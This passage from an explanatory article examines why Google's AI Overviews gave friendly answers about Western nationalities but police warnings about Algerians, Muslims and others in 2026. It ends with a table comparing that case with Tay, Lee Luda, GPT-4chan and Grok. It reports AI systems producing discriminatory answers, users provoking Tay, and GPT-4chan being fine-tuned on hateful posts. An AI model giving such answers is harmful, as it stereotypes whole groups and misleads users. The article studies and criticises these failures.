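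The answers about Western nationalities were much friendlier. Hajdari (2026), in *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian*, describes an answer that suggested making tea for a Briton. In a French search publicised by the comedian Alicia C'est Tout, the answer about an Italian mentioned charm, while the one about an Algerian gave the police phone number. The answers also differed by religion. The information retrieval researcher Mitra (2026), in *Reflections on Google’s AI Overview for “am alone with a muslim” query*, reproduced a harmful answer about a Muslim but did not get one for a Christian or Hindu. Islam Channel's *I am alone with a Muslim* reports a similar contrast between the answers about a Muslim and an Israeli.

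Google replied on X on 20 August that the results were "not what they should be" and that it was working on improvements. It also said the answers varied with the exact search and the problem was not specific to one group. According to Shopifreaks' *Google says it is fixing AI Overviews* (2026), Google told Futurism, which had published the first report, that the word "alone" had triggered a safety flag.

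Results for searches about nationalities became neutral after Futurism contacted Google, but a search about someone from Virginia Beach, an American city, still returned the warning. This partly supports Google's explanation, because a person from Virginia Beach is not from an obvious minority, so the system seems to have given warnings for some searches regardless of prejudice. However, the flag does not explain why the word "alone" led to a police number for an Algerian but a remark about charm for an Italian.

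The warning may have been the default, which the system replaced when it associated a group with something light-hearted. Travel pages and jokes about Italian charm or British tea are easy to find. Groups without such associations would keep the warning even if no source called them dangerous. The result would still be discriminatory, because users would see some foreigners as pleasant company and others as a risk. This explanation is speculative and does not account for every answer. Hajdari reports that a search about a Haitian produced a reply that nationality made no difference.

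Chance may also have exaggerated some of the contrasts. Mitra notes that results probably vary by place, time and user, and that Google may choose randomly among answers. If the system gave a warning half the time for every group, and someone searched once for an Algerian and once for an Italian, only the Algerian search would produce a warning a quarter of the time. People would be more likely to share those screenshots than the others. But chance is a poor explanation for the whole pattern, because testers working separately in English and French found differences in much the same direction.

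None of these reports traced the warnings to a particular hateful page or post, but AI Overviews draw on web pages, and the sources have clearly mattered in other cases. Google limited the use of user-generated content after absurd answers in 2024, such as one about how many rocks to eat, according to its blog post *AI Overviews*. Yet Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026) reports that a test by the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media found that Google's AI search features treated forum and social media posts as comparable to medical institutions and peer-reviewed research.

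Google blamed retrieval for a different answer in July 2026, after users compared searches asking whether it was acceptable to want only a white doctor or only a Black doctor and found that the answers differed in style. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Blames Website For Race Based AI Overview Response* (2026) reports that Google attributed the answer to the websites it had used. Google did not give this explanation in its reported statements on the case about being alone with someone, so the two cases may not have had the same cause.

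Tests of other chatbots suggest that Google's search results were not the only problem. In *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans*, Saliou (2026) tried similar prompts on Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude. All three favoured the Western nationalities she tested over several African ones, to varying degrees, and presented Roma people as dangerous. ChatGPT and Claude gave comparable answers only when asked directly. Saliou attributes the result about Roma people to widespread prejudice against them.

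Giskard, a company that tests AI systems, examined 23 models in ten languages and found harmful associations in all of them, according to LeMagIT's *Tous les grands modèles d’IA véhiculent des stéréotypes « préjudiciables » (étude)* (2026). The models included ones from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Training data is a plausible contributor to such similar prejudice, because these competing companies train on much of the same public web. The prejudice may not come from social media, however, since news reports about crime could have the same effect.

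Google could investigate this by rerunning the searches with retrieval switched off and then with the safety flag switched off. If the warnings about Algerians still appeared without retrieved pages, the pages could not be the only cause. Hajdari reports that by 26 August the original searches no longer produced the same results, so outsiders can no longer study the fault by repeating them.

### Which failures could moderation have prevented?

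| Case | Groups affected | Most likely route | Evidence for the route | Would better moderation of the source have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Jews, women, Mexicans, transgender people | Live users | Strong that users provoked it; weak that it learned lasting prejudice from them | Partly, if Twitter had blocked abuse within minutes |
| Lee Luda, 2020–21 | Lesbians, disabled people | Private messages that the system stored and reused | Strong | No, because the messages were private |
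| GPT-4chan, 2022 | Jews, Black people and other minorities | Fine-tuning on posts from /pol/ | Very strong | Yes, if it had removed the hate before anyone copied the posts |
| Grok, July 2025 | Jews | Instructions, combined with users' posts | Fairly strong for the instructions; training is plausible but untested | Partly |
| AI Overviews, August 2026 | Africans, South Asians, Muslims and others | Unclear; a safety flag played some part | Weak | Unknown |

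GPT-4chan is the only case in which moderating the source would probably have prevented the failure. If 4chan had removed hateful posts quickly, a model trained on /pol/ would have learned a much milder style. Stricter moderation in 2022 would have come too late, because the archive Kilcher used already existed. He had also chosen the board because it was offensive, so if it had been civil, he might have looked for a worse one.

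Moderators would have had to act much faster than usual to prevent the Tay and Grok failures, because both chatbots could respond to a post within minutes. Moderation would also have missed users who broke no rule, such as someone who asked Tay whether the Holocaust had happened. Microsoft could have disabled Tay's "repeat after me" feature, and xAI could have tested Grok's instructions on hostile threads before using them.

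Scatter Lab's messages came from private KakaoTalk conversations, so no platform moderators had screened them. The company had every possible reply in a database before the launch. Checking 100 million messages by hand was impractical, but the company could have run a classifier over them and reviewed the chatbot's replies to testers' questions about minorities.

Google has not fully explained what caused the AI Overviews failure, so it is unclear whether better moderation would have prevented it. If the system relied on hateful forum posts, removing them or excluding forums from its sources could have helped. If it learned from ordinary news to associate certain nationalities with danger, or if the safety flag was at fault, even perfect moderation of social media would have made little difference.
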